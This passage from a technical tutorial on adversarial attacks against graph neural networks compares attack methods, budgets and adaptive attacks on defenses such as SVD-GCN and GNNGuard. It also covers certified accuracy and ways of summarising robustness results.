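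On a very large graph, most node pairs never enter a block, but an attack can be effective without finding the best edges, as long as it finds enough good ones. On small graphs, PR-BCD does about as well as PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size matters more on larger graphs, so a larger block is worth trying if the attack is weak there.

| Attack | Goal | Best suited to | Search | Practical size |
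|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges, DICE | Either | Control for any test | None | Any |
| Nettack | One node | Evasion or poisoning | Greedy, exact surrogate scores | PubMed, but slow on ogbn-arxiv |
| Metattack | Whole test set | Poisoning | Greedy, gradients through training | About 20,000 nodes |
| PGD | Either | Evasion, or poisoning as Meta-PGD | All pairs at once | Limited by memory for all pairs |
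| PR-BCD | Either | Evasion, or poisoning with meta-gradients | Random blocks of pairs | Much larger graphs |

### Why greedy attacks tend to be weaker

Nettack and Metattack are greedy: at each step they make the best single change available and never undo it, so they can miss changes that work well together. Suppose change X alone would lower the model's margin by 3, while Y and Z would each lower it by 2. If Y and Z together would lower it by 6, but X with either of them by only 4, a greedy attack with a budget of two changes picks X first and lowers the margin by only 4. PGD can reduce the weight on X later in the search.

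Xu and colleagues' results allow a fairly well-controlled comparison. They attacked a GCN with fixed weights by changing up to 5% of the edges. Their "greedy" attack is Meta-Self without retraining.

| Attack | Cora, misclassified | CiteSeer, misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
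| PGD, margin loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

PGD beat the greedy attack by 1.4 to 2.8 points. The researchers who ran this comparison had proposed PGD themselves, so they may have tuned it more carefully, but Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that Meta-PGD often beats Metattack. Meta-Self's poor result here is consistent with its design, because it alters a graph before a model is retrained on it, and this model was not retrained.

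When the budget is a single change, Nettack's greedy search has no disadvantage because it tries every option. In Ngo and colleagues' evasion tests with one change, PR-BCD still made the GCN misclassify 34.5% of CiteSeer targets, compared with 28.1% for Nettack. The difference, if it is more than noise, probably comes from the surrogate or the loss.

One practical advantage of greedy attacks is that a single run gives results for every smaller budget. The first 100 changes of a 1,000-change attack, for example, are also the attack for a budget of 100. PGD needs a new run for each budget.

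### What the attack should maximise

Accuracy doesn't change until a prediction flips, so it can't guide a gradient-based search, and the attacker maximises a substitute loss instead. Many attacks use cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, but Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that a higher cross-entropy doesn't always mean a stronger attack.

An example with two nodes and two possible classes shows why. The margin is the true class's score minus the other class's score, so a negative margin is an error. An attacker could move a node that is already wrong from −2 to −5, which adds no error, or move a correct node from 0.5 to −0.5, which adds one. The table gives the attacker's gain from each change under three losses.

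| Loss to maximise | Already wrong, −2 to −5 | Newly wrong, 0.5 to −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.88 | 0.50 |
| Negative margin | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Negative tanh of the margin | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The first two losses favor the useless change, while the third favors the useful one because tanh flattens out for large margins. The plain margin works well for a single target, since the attack can't waste its budget on other nodes. For global attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues use the tanh version or a margin between probabilities, which is also bounded above and below.

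With Xu and colleagues' margin loss, the attacker gains nothing more from a node once it is misclassified by a chosen margin. In their results above, this loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy on Cora and about one point better on CiteSeer, so the choice of loss doesn't always matter much, at least for an undefended GCN at this budget. Trying two or three losses and keeping the most damaging graph takes little extra work and guards against picking a weak loss.

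An attack's other settings also need tuning, because a model that withstands a badly tuned attack may not be robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the popular Adam optimizer can weaken Metattack and that plain gradient descent can make it more effective.

### What a percentage budget allows

If every change adds an edge, a 5% budget on Cora's largest component (253 changes) creates 506 new edge ends, enough to give one paper in five a false neighbour. With a 25% budget (1,267 changes), papers gain an average of one false neighbour each, in addition to about four real ones.

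In Jin and colleagues' results, Metattack reduced the number of test papers the GCN classified correctly by about 138 at a 5% budget and about 716 at 25%. That is roughly half a paper per change, and the three budgets in between give similar figures. The large drop at 25% therefore comes more from the number of changes than from any increase in the damage each one does.

The same percentage can affect a very different share of the test nodes on another dataset. On Texas, 5% allows 14 changes, or 15 if the code rounds up. Fourteen added links have 28 ends, enough to give about three-quarters of the 37 test pages a false neighbour. On Cora, 5% allows 253 added links, whose 506 ends can reach at most about a quarter of the 1,988 test papers. The difference comes mainly from the splits, since the test set contains 20% of the nodes in Texas and 80% in Cora.

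A percentage also needs a clear denominator. Wang and colleagues' defense adds synthetic edges to an attacked graph. On CiteSeer, it adds 785 edges, which lowers the ratio of changes to edges from 25% to about 20.6% even though every false edge remains. Wang and colleagues rightly call this a denominator effect. Reporting the number of changes avoids the problem.

### A fixed count or a share of the degree

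For targeted attacks, some researchers allow the same number of changes for every node, and others scale the number with the node's degree. Ngo and colleagues allow one to five changes. In their main comparison, Mujkanovic and colleagues allow as many changes as the target has neighbours, and Zügner and colleagues allow two more than that. The table shows what share of a target's neighbours would be false after the attack if every change added an edge.

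| Degree of target | 5 changes | Changes equal to degree | Degree plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 56% | 50% | 60% |
| 14 | 26% | 50% | 53% |
| 100 | 5% | 50% | 50% |

Well-connected nodes look safe under a fixed attack budget, but most of their advantage disappears when the budget grows with the node's degree. When Nettack could make as many changes as the target's degree plus two, the model still correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours and only 5% of those with more than 100.

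A fixed count suits an attacker who pays for each false link, such as someone buying fake followers. A proportional budget is better for measuring what share of a node's neighbourhood must be false before the model fails. A global budget normally sets no limit per node, so an attacker can make far more changes to one paper's links than either targeted budget would allow.

### Noticeable changes

Zügner and colleagues argued that a small budget doesn't guarantee a realistic graph, so they also required the degree distribution to stay nearly the same. Their test assumes that the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, a pattern called a power law. It compares how well one shared value of $\alpha$ fits both graphs with how well two separate values fit:

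$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\,l(D_{\text{clean}})+l(D_{\text{attacked}})-l(D_{\text{both}})\,\big] < 0.004$$

Each $l$ is the log-likelihood of a list of degrees, and $D_{\text{both}}$ is the two lists combined. The threshold is so strict that two independent lists drawn from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time.

When Nettack changes a paper's features, a rule lets it add a word only if that word often occurs alongside the paper's existing words. Under this rule, Nettack added words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian" to papers on neural networks, instead of the words such as "david" that it added without the rule.

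Neither rule restricts the attacker much. Zügner and Günnemann found that the degree test barely weakened Metattack on CiteSeer, and for that reason they recommend always using it. But this also means the test rules out few harmful changes. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that an attacker could rewire the entire graph without changing any node's degree, by repeatedly taking two edges and swapping their endpoints.

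*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) proposes an additional check, degree assortativity, which is the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar degree. *Structack* (2021) also compares clustering coefficients, which measure how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. Mujkanovic and colleagues use only a budget, because they want the strongest possible attack. The degree test is still in use, for example in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025).

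### Whether the original label is still right

Even a change that nobody notices can make the original label wrong. An altered photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat, and a person can check this by looking, which isn't possible for whether a paper with four new citations to genetics papers still looks like a paper on neural networks.

Gosch and colleagues studied this on synthetic graphs, where they could calculate the right answer. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes have a 0.63% chance of a link if they share a class and a 0.15% chance if they don't. These probabilities give an average degree of about 3.9 and an edge homophily of about 0.81, as in Cora. Each node has features, and a number $K$ sets how far apart the two classes' features are.

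The best possible classifier for these graphs weighs the evidence from edges and features. If a node has $s$ neighbours in its own class and $d$ in the other, the log-odds in favor of its own class are approximately

$$(s-d)\,\ln\frac{0.63}{0.15} + \text{feature evidence} \approx 1.44\,(s-d) + \text{feature evidence}$$

On average, a node's features add $K^2/2$ to the log-odds of its own class. Ignoring the very weak evidence from missing edges, a node with three neighbours in its own class, one in the other and average features at $K=1$ has log-odds of about 3.4. Each false edge subtracts 1.44, so after three false edges even the best classifier would choose the other class.

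The table shows how often this happens when the attacker uses the whole budget to add links to the other class. At $K=1$, the best classifier is right 68% of the time from features alone and 92% of the time with the edges as well. This 24-point gain is similar to the 21 points that citations add on Cora in Jin and colleagues' experiments. At $K=3$, the best classifier is already right 93% of the time from features alone.

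| Budget per node | Most likely class changes, $K=1$ | Most likely class changes, $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% |
| Degree | 55.4% | 21.9% |
| Degree plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% |

Nettack's original experiments use a budget of the target node's degree plus two. If Cora ML is at all like the synthetic graphs with $K=1$, a model that failed on nearly every target with this budget may only have predicted what the best classifier would.

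A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its original prediction even though another class has become more likely. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. With $K=0.5$ and a budget equal to the target's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack. An MLP is an extreme case because it never responds to edges. Combining the GCN with label propagation reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering clean accuracy.

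It may be wrong to call this over-robustness a failure. A false citation doesn't change what a paper is about, and a fraudster who links to honest customers is still a fraudster, so a user would want the model to keep predicting the original label. The best classifier in these experiments also assumes that every edge arose naturally. Someone who expects an attack should trust edges less, which makes some over-robustness a sensible precaution. However, the experiments show that an attack with a large budget can remove the evidence for the original label, so even a very good model can't be expected to recover it.

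The evidence from real graphs is weaker, because nobody knows the best classifier for them. On Cora ML, Gosch and colleagues found that a weak attack could add more than ten edges to the median paper with one neighbour without changing its predicted topic. They suspect over-robustness, but the paper's words may have been enough to identify its topic.

Their results are more reassuring for comparing models. On the synthetic graphs, strong attacks gave consistent rankings whether or not the measure allowed for changed classes, but weak attacks could give quite different rankings.

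This matters most for targets with few neighbours. Ngo and colleagues include low-degree nodes and allow up to five changes, so some of their successful attacks may have removed most of the evidence for the original class. Jin and colleagues also allow up to five changes, but only on nodes with more than ten neighbours. If a target had nine neighbours in its own class and two in others, most of its neighbours would still be in its own class after five false edges were added. The fall in their GCN's accuracy from 81.4% to 55.5% is therefore better evidence of a real weakness in the model.

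A simple check on homophilous graphs is to count the attacked nodes that still have more neighbours in their own class than in any other. Errors on these nodes are the most convincing evidence that the model is not robust.

### Choosing the target nodes

Attacking every test node separately takes too long, so researchers choose a sample. Many follow Zügner and colleagues, who took 40 correctly classified test nodes per split. They chose the ten with the highest classification margins (the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class), the ten with the lowest, and 20 more at random.

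This sample covers easy and hard targets but doesn't represent the test set. The ten lowest-margin nodes are a quarter of the sample but well under 1% of the correctly classified nodes in Cora ML. To cover high-degree nodes better, Ngo and colleagues use 50 targets: ten each with the highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin and lowest margin, and ten chosen at random. Only a fifth of this sample is random, so the success rate on either sample doesn't estimate the rate for a typical node.

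The model used to select the target nodes also affects the results. Zügner and colleagues used the surrogate's predictions, so the GCN under test classified only 90% of the targets correctly before the attack. Ngo and colleagues avoid this by using the predictions of the model under test, but each model then has its own set of targets, and a defense may look better than a GCN partly because its targets were easier.

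Researchers can solve both problems by attacking the same random sample of test nodes for every model, including nodes that a model already misclassifies. This gives ordinary clean and attacked accuracies. The sample has to be large enough to keep the standard error small. If half the predictions survive the attack, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 40 nodes and about 3.5 with 200. Researchers who want to study nodes with extreme degrees or margins can attack extra nodes and report those results separately.

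## Testing a defense with attacks designed against it

An attack tests a model on one altered graph, and another graph within the same budget might lower its accuracy further. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest that any allowed graph would produce:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy}=\min_{\tilde{A}\in\Phi(A)}\text{accuracy}(\tilde{A})\ \le\ \text{attacked accuracy}$$

An attack picks one graph $\tilde{A}$ from the set of allowed graphs $\Phi(A)$, and this may not be the graph that lowers accuracy most. (Under poisoning, the model first trains on $\tilde{A}$.) Attacked accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. If a defense keeps 75% accuracy under an attack that leaves a GCN with 50%, the defense may be more robust, or the attack may be badly suited to it.

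### Transferred and adaptive attacks

Attacks are often poorly matched to the defense, because most researchers compute the changes on an undefended GCN and then test the defense on the altered graph. This is called a transfer attack, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found it so widespread that papers often don't mention using it. An adaptive attack instead uses knowledge of the defense to choose the changes.

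GCN-Jaccard, for example, deletes edges between papers with too few words in common. Suppose it deletes an edge only if the two papers share no words. An attack computed on an ordinary GCN may well join such papers, and the defense will delete those edges before they do any harm. An attacker who knows about the filter will instead add the most damaging edge between papers that share at least one word. The same model's attacked accuracy can then drop sharply.

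In the five-paper example, the filter even helps the attacker. The false edge A–E survives because both papers contain the word "gene", but the real citation D–E disappears because D and E share no words. E then has one link fewer, so its features count for more in A's sum:

$$h_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(1,1)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}}(1,0)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}(0,1)=(0.622,\ 0.742)$$

Genetics now leads by 0.120, compared with 0.045 without the defense.

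Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem earlier. As Mujkanovic and colleagues recount, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting attacks, and Athalye and others then showed how to break seven of the nine defenses they studied. Adaptive attacks became the standard way to test defenses for image classifiers, but almost nobody who proposed a defense for GNNs adopted them.

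### Seven defenses under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses by how they work and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited of each kind. They chose before running any experiments, so they could not have picked the easiest ones to break. They left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would have to work backward through the many attacks inside each training run.

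| Defense | How it is meant to work | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | Deletes edges between papers with dissimilar words | Considers only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the adjacency matrix | Favors edges that survive the simplification |
| Pro-GNN | Learns a cleaner graph during training | Uses several copies of the model with different random seeds |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly blanked features | Starts from a strong attack on Pro-GNN |
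| GNNGuard | Removes or weakens edges between dissimilar nodes | Computes gradients even for edges that the filter would remove |
| RGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain features | Needs almost no adaptation |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median | Computes gradients for all possible neighbours |

Every defense was tested against global and targeted attacks, under both evasion and poisoning, on five splits of two graphs. The global attacks had budgets of up to 15% of the edges. The targeted attacks were run on 120 nodes per split, 20 from each of six degree groups, with budgets of up to twice the target's degree.

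One of the graphs was CiteSeer. The paper calls the other Cora ML, but its dataset table lists 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and 1,433 features, which match the largest component of ordinary Cora. The results on that graph are probably better compared with other results on Cora than with those on Cora ML.

Many of the defenses did badly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for settings that made each one more robust to adaptive attacks without lowering its clean accuracy. They tuned the GCN the same way. Tuning gave the defenses a fair chance, but it also made the GCN harder to beat than one with default settings.

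Their procedure for designing an attack starts with attempts that need little computation, such as reusing false edges from an attack on a similar model. The attacker then runs a gradient attack on the defense itself. If part of the defense blocks or distorts the gradients, the attacker replaces it with something smoother or switches it off during the search, but must restore the complete defense before measuring the final accuracy. The next step is to tune the attack's loss and other settings. For each budget, they kept the lowest accuracy from all their attempts, so one failed attack could not make a defense look robust.

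A simpler option for targeted attacks, called greedy brute force, tries every possible edge change at the target or its neighbours on the defended model itself, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. It needs no gradients or special design, so it is adaptive for any defense. It was often the strongest targeted attack.

### Why SVD-GCN failed

SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the matrix's strongest patterns (50 of them in this study) and discards the finer detail. The idea came from the observation that Nettack's false edges mostly affect this finer detail, so discarding it filters out many of them.

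The defense preserves links to well-connected papers, and can even amplify them, because they fit the strongest patterns. Suppose paper H has links to four other papers, while X and Y are linked only to each other. A rank-2 approximation keeps H's four links at their full weight of 1 and erases the link between X and Y. If an attacker links X to one of H's neighbours, the new approximation gives the false link a weight of 0.50. If the attacker links X to H instead, the false link gets a weight of 1.17, and H's real links drop to 0.95.

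The adaptive attacks on SVD-GCN did mostly join nodes of very high degree. Finding these edges was harder than for GCN-Jaccard and took about three days of work, compared with half an hour. The difficulty was that gradients through the approximation are unstable. An ordinary gradient attack might have done little damage for this technical reason, and the defense would have looked robust. During the search, Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the approximation with a formula that has usable gradients:

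$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx \text{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W$$

LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Each entry of $W$ estimates how much of a change to the corresponding pair of nodes would remain after the approximation.

The resulting attacks lowered accuracy to 24% and 9% in the two global settings, with budgets of only 2.5% of edges for poisoning and 5% for evasion. An accuracy of 9% is worse than random guessing, and both results are far below the 62.1% that Jin and colleagues' model scored without any edges. So the defense seems to have made the model much less robust, even though it looked good against the attack that inspired it.

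The paper that proposed SVD-GCN had included an adaptive attack. It did less damage, even though it broke the usual rules by making fractional changes throughout the adjacency matrix. Adaptive attacks can be weak, so calling a test "adaptive" is not enough to show that it was hard.

SVD-GCN is an extreme case of a common pattern, in which researchers find a property that separates one attack's false edges from real ones and build a filter around it. An attacker can evade the filter simply by choosing false edges without that property. Successful attacks on GCN-Jaccard, for example, joined papers in different classes as often as attacks on a GCN did, so shared words were a poor sign that an edge was safe.

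### How much robustness was left

On average, the adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by about 40% compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The measure summarises accuracy over a range of attack budgets, with an MLP's accuracy as the zero point for global attacks, so a 40% drop does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points.

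Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that the original papers overstated robustness by roughly 40%. They compared their own transfer attacks with their own adaptive attacks rather than repeating each paper's experiment. Their global transfer attacks combined several methods and were probably stronger than most papers' attacks, so the original papers may have overstated robustness by even more.

Under global attack, almost half of the defenses did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers reported. GRAND was a good choice on CiteSeer but less so on Cora.

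Both scores in this comparison are upper bounds, so a better attack could change their order. But researchers have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, while the attacks on the other models were new, so the GCN's bound is probably tighter. Future attacks are therefore more likely to lower the defenses' scores than the GCN's.

The study's main limitation is its coverage. It tests seven defenses, none later than 2022, on two small citation graphs. It also includes one test on ogbn-arxiv, which uses a single random seed and a version of GCN-Jaccard for non-binary features. In that test, the defense seemed to help against a transferred attack but was slightly worse than a GCN under an adaptive one.

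### A reusable set of attacked graphs

Few researchers will spend three days attacking every rival defense, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their attacks as a robustness "unit test" that anyone can run on a new defense. If the defense loses its advantage over a GCN on any of these graphs, it is not robust in the worst case, and researchers don't need to design a new attack to show this. Each graph should be used with the split it was made for, because the test nodes differ between splits.

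Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. When Mujkanovic and colleagues transferred their strongest global attacks between models, the attack made for a model did the most damage to it in 15 of 16 cases. Attacks made for Pro-GNN often transferred well, but SVD-GCN would have partly passed the test if the collection had left out the graphs made for it.

The unit test is still in use. *GPromptShield* (2026) includes it in the evaluation of its defense for graph prompt tuning, a way of adapting a pretrained GNN to a new task. The paper counts about 2,700 graphs in the collection and describes them as a minimal standard for adaptive robustness. That description is fair, but nobody designed these graphs to defeat *GPromptShield*'s own method, so they are transfer attacks against it, as they are against any new defense.

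### Two verdicts on GNNGuard

GNNGuard was one of the seven defenses, but Mujkanovic and colleagues do not name it among those that kept an advantage. Ngo and colleagues, however, rank it as the most effective defense on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. With one changed edge, it misclassified an average of 5.9% of target nodes even under poisoning. With five changed edges, it misclassified an average of 17.6% across evasion and poisoning.

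The attackers in the two studies had different knowledge. Ngo and colleagues wanted to test a practical situation in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy, so they excluded attacks designed to get around a defense's main mechanism and computed the changes on undefended surrogates. GNNGuard removes edges between nodes whose features have a cosine similarity below 0.1, which probably stopped many of the false edges. The adaptive attacks avoided this filter by joining nodes with very similar features. They also relied more on deleting real edges, which a filter cannot restore.

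The benchmark's figures suggest that the transferred attacks were poorly suited to GNNGuard. The table shows how often GNNGuard misclassified the targets after one edge change in the evasion setting.

| Attack on GNNGuard | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge | 5.1% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Nettack | 6.8% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| PGD | 6.8% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| PR-BCD | 8.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |

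On CiteSeer and PubMed, a random edge did at least as much damage as the optimised attacks. The differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which reach nearly five points. On an undefended GCN, however, Nettack did two to three times as much damage as a random edge. An optimised attack that can't clearly beat random edges is unlikely to be close to the worst case. The problem is more pronounced with GRAND, where the benchmark's largely random baseline, L¹D-RND, was the most effective of the seven attacks in 26 of 30 cases.

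Ngo and colleagues ran an adaptive version of PR-BCD, but only on ElasticGNN and on RGCN, which they call RobustGCN. They describe the differences from the transferred version as marginal. On Cora, with two changes after training, the adaptive version made RGCN misclassify only 49.3% of the targets, compared with 58.0% for the transferred version. An attacker who knows the defense can still use the transferred changes, so their best attack should be at least as strong as the transferred one. A result like this usually means that the adaptive search went badly, so it isn't evidence that adaptive attacks are unnecessary.

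Both findings about GNNGuard can therefore be true. It helps a lot against standard attacks prepared on a GCN, and much less, if at all, against attacks designed specifically to defeat it. The first result is useful to users who mainly expect off-the-shelf attacks, but anyone who wants to call the model robust without qualification needs the second.

Counting on attackers not to know the defense would be risky, because GNNGuard's code is public and an attacker could easily guess how to evade its filter, even without the model's weights. But Mujkanovic and colleagues gave their attackers perfect knowledge of the model, its weights and the data, which few real attackers would have. A useful test between these extremes would give the attacker the method but not the weights. The researcher would train a second copy of GNNGuard, design the attack on that copy and measure the damage to the first.

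For a budget of one edge, trying every relevant change could settle much of the disagreement. A Cora paper with four neighbours has about 12,400 edge changes that involve the paper or one of those neighbours. Under evasion, checking each change takes one new prediction. Checking them all would come very close to the worst case for GNNGuard and would show how far the benchmark's misclassification rates are below it.

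### An adaptive test from 2026

Wang and colleagues tested RGDM, a recent defense that adds synthetic nodes to an attacked graph, against adaptive attacks. They combined it with SG-GSR, an existing robust GNN. In the standard test, Metattack alters 25% of the edges before RGDM adds its nodes. In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the whole method and alters the graph after RGDM has added the nodes, making the same number of changes as in the standard test. A second version of the adaptive attack also computes gradients through RGDM's selection of reliable edges.

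| Accuracy on Cora | SG-GSR | SG-GSR with RGDM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Metattack | 77.8% | 79.1% |
| Adaptive attack on the final graph | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| Adaptive attack through edge selection | 74.5% | 76.9% |

The adaptive attack lowered SG-GSR's accuracy by 3.0 points, so the standard test had overstated the robustness of even a strong baseline. RGDM lost only 1.3 points, and its lead over SG-GSR grew from 1.3 points to 3.0. That lead was statistically significant over ten runs (p = 0.006).

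These losses are small compared with SVD-GCN's, but the attack may have been far from the worst case. It was a form of Metattack, which is greedy, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have computed gradients through all the random steps that generate the nodes. They say the results do not show that the defense is immune to other adaptive attacks.

The two tests also differ in when the attack happens. In the standard test, RGDM's generator learns from an attacked graph, but the adaptive attack comes after the synthetic nodes are added, so the generator seems to have learned from a clean graph. The adaptive attacker therefore knows more, but RGDM also has better training data. An attacker who anticipated RGDM and poisoned the graph before the generator trained might do more damage than either test shows.

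Plain SG-GSR's accuracy was 0.3 points lower in the second adaptive version on each of the four datasets tested. It is unclear why, since the edge selection step belongs to RGDM's generator, which plain SG-GSR does not use. The difference is too small to change the conclusion, but it makes the exact size of RGDM's lead harder to interpret.

### Certified accuracy

However many attacks a defense survives, a better one may exist. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no allowed change can alter the model's prediction for a particular node. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and for which it has such a proof. This gives a lower bound to match the upper bound from attacks:

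$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{worst-case accuracy}\ \le\ \text{attacked accuracy}$$

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Fifteen classifiers vote on whether each of ten papers is about neural networks or genetics. They train on separate parts of the data, so each changed edge can affect only one classifier. (*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* uses a similar vote, but in its method one change can alter several classifiers' votes.) The attacker is allowed to change up to three edges for each paper.

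Suppose the ten papers receive 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9, 9, 8 and 6 correct votes. Eight votes make a majority, so clean accuracy is 90%. Three changes can switch at most three votes, so a paper with at least 11 correct votes keeps its majority whichever three changes the attacker makes. Five papers have that many, so certified accuracy is 50%.

Now suppose the best known attack flips only the paper with eight correct votes and one of the two with nine. Attacked accuracy is then 70%. The true worst-case accuracy is 50%, 60% or 70%, depending on how many of the two papers that were neither flipped nor certified could be flipped by a stronger attack. A better certificate might prove that they are safe, since this one assumes that every changed edge switches a vote, which may be impossible in practice.

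Papers seldom report both bounds, mainly because most defenses have no certificate. Ngo and colleagues left certified accuracy out of their benchmark because most of the defenses they tested had no certification code or compatible implementation. Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded training methods based on certificates, saying that provable robustness is not suited to tests with attacks.

A certificate's lower bound on accuracy can be paired with an attack's upper bound only if both concern the same model, test nodes, allowed changes and budget. In the example, the certificate covers the vote of 15 classifiers, so it wouldn't apply to a single GCN trained on all the data. Similarly, a guarantee against three changes per paper wouldn't give a lower bound for a global attack on 25% of the edges.

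The MLP baseline does not use edges, so no attack on edges can affect it, and its certified accuracy against such attacks equals its clean accuracy. If a defense's certified accuracy on the same split is lower than the MLP's, a user who needs a guarantee against false edges would do better to discard the graph and use the MLP.

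## Summarising results: accuracy drops, curves and standard deviations

A robustness experiment produces one accuracy for every combination of model, attack, budget, split and run. A reader usually sees only an average with a ± after it, and often only one summary figure, such as the drop in accuracy. Different summaries of the same results can rank the models differently.

### Drops and misclassification rates

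The table below shows accuracy on Cora as the attack budget grows. The Metattack results come from Wang and colleagues, who tested a GCN and Pro-GNN, the defense that learns a cleaner graph during training. The MLP row is Jin and colleagues' result for a GCN without edges. The second attack is invented to show what happens when a study runs more than one attack.

| Accuracy on Cora (%) | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
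|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Metattack | 83.5 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 59.6 | 47.5 |
| GCN, second attack (invented) | 83.5 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Pro-GNN, Metattack | 83.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 69.7 |
| MLP | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 |

The simplest summary is the drop in percentage points. With Metattack at 25%, the GCN loses 83.5 − 47.5 = 36.0 points and Pro-GNN loses 13.3. The relative drop is the point drop divided by the clean accuracy, which gives 43% for the GCN and 16% for Pro-GNN. "Accuracy fell by 43%" is ambiguous because it could also mean a fall of 43 points, which would have left the GCN with 40.5% instead of 47.5%.

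A third measure is the misclassification rate among nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, which Ngo and colleagues use. It is close to the relative drop but not identical, because an attack can also turn a wrong prediction into a right one. Let $n$ be the number of test nodes, $C$ the number that were right before the attack, $L$ the number that went from right to wrong and $G$ the number that went from wrong to right:

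$$\text{drop}=\frac{L-G}{n},\qquad \text{relative drop}=\frac{L-G}{C},\qquad \text{misclassification rate}=\frac{L}{C}$$

The GCN correctly classified about 1,660 of 1,988 test papers before the attack and 944 after it. If 40 papers went from wrong to right, then 756 went from right to wrong. The misclassification rate would then be 45.5%, compared with a relative drop in accuracy of 43.1%.

Under poisoning, this rate can be above zero even without an attack, because the model is retrained from different starting weights and its predictions for nodes near the boundary between two classes may change. This could affect Ngo and colleagues' results, since a fifth of their target nodes are the ones with the lowest margins. On Squirrel, Nettack made RUNG misclassify 0.3% of the targets in the evasion setting and 6.5% in the poisoning setting, and some of that increase may be due to retraining alone.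 Retraining the model on the clean graph and counting the changed predictions would show how much.

### When the smallest drop is not the best result

On PubMed, Wang and colleagues compare two robust GNNs, HANG and SG-GSR, under Metattack:

| Model | Clean | Attacked, 25% | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 85.1% | 85.1% | 0.0 |
| SG-GSR | 87.7% | 87.2% | 0.5 |

HANG has the smaller drop, but SG-GSR is more accurate both before and after the attack, so these figures give no reason to prefer HANG. Ranking models by their drop favours those with low clean accuracy, because they have less accuracy to lose. A program that labels every paper with the same class would rank first, with a drop of zero. The drop is useful for describing how much an attack damaged one model, but attacked accuracy is a better basis for choosing between models, provided it is reported with clean accuracy.

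### Curves and the strongest attack at each budget

Which of two models appears more robust can depend on the budget the researcher picked. In Wang and colleagues' results on Cora, HANG is 2.2 points ahead of GCORN at a budget of 5% and 0.8 points behind it at 25%. Plotting each model's accuracy against budget shows where the curves cross.

If a study runs several attacks, the curve should use the strongest one at each budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues call this an envelope curve. They also let an attack with a smaller budget count at every larger one, because an attacker who may change 10% of the edges is free to change only 5%. For the GCN in the table, the envelope is

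| Budget | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope, GCN | 83.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 65.1 | 59.6 | 47.5 |

The value at 5% comes from the second attack. The graph altered by that attack at 5% still lowers accuracy the most at 10%, where both attacks leave accuracy above 70.0%. From 15% onward, Metattack is stronger.

Attacks sometimes get weaker with a larger budget. On ogbn-arxiv, Ngo and colleagues found that PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 40.7% of the targets with four changed edges and 39.3% with five. The difference is probably noise, but an envelope would keep the 40.7% as the value for five edges.

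An envelope depends on the attacks it includes, so a model tested with ten attacks will tend to have a lower envelope than an equally robust model tested with two. Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced this problem by also testing each defense on the strongest altered graphs from all the other defenses, although in most cases these graphs changed the envelope very little.

### The area under the curve

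The area under the curve (AUC) turns the whole curve into one number. Joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area by the range of budgets gives the average accuracy over that range. (This has nothing to do with ROC AUC, the ranking measure for Minesweeper and similar graphs.) For the GCN under Metattack, with six budgets five points apart,

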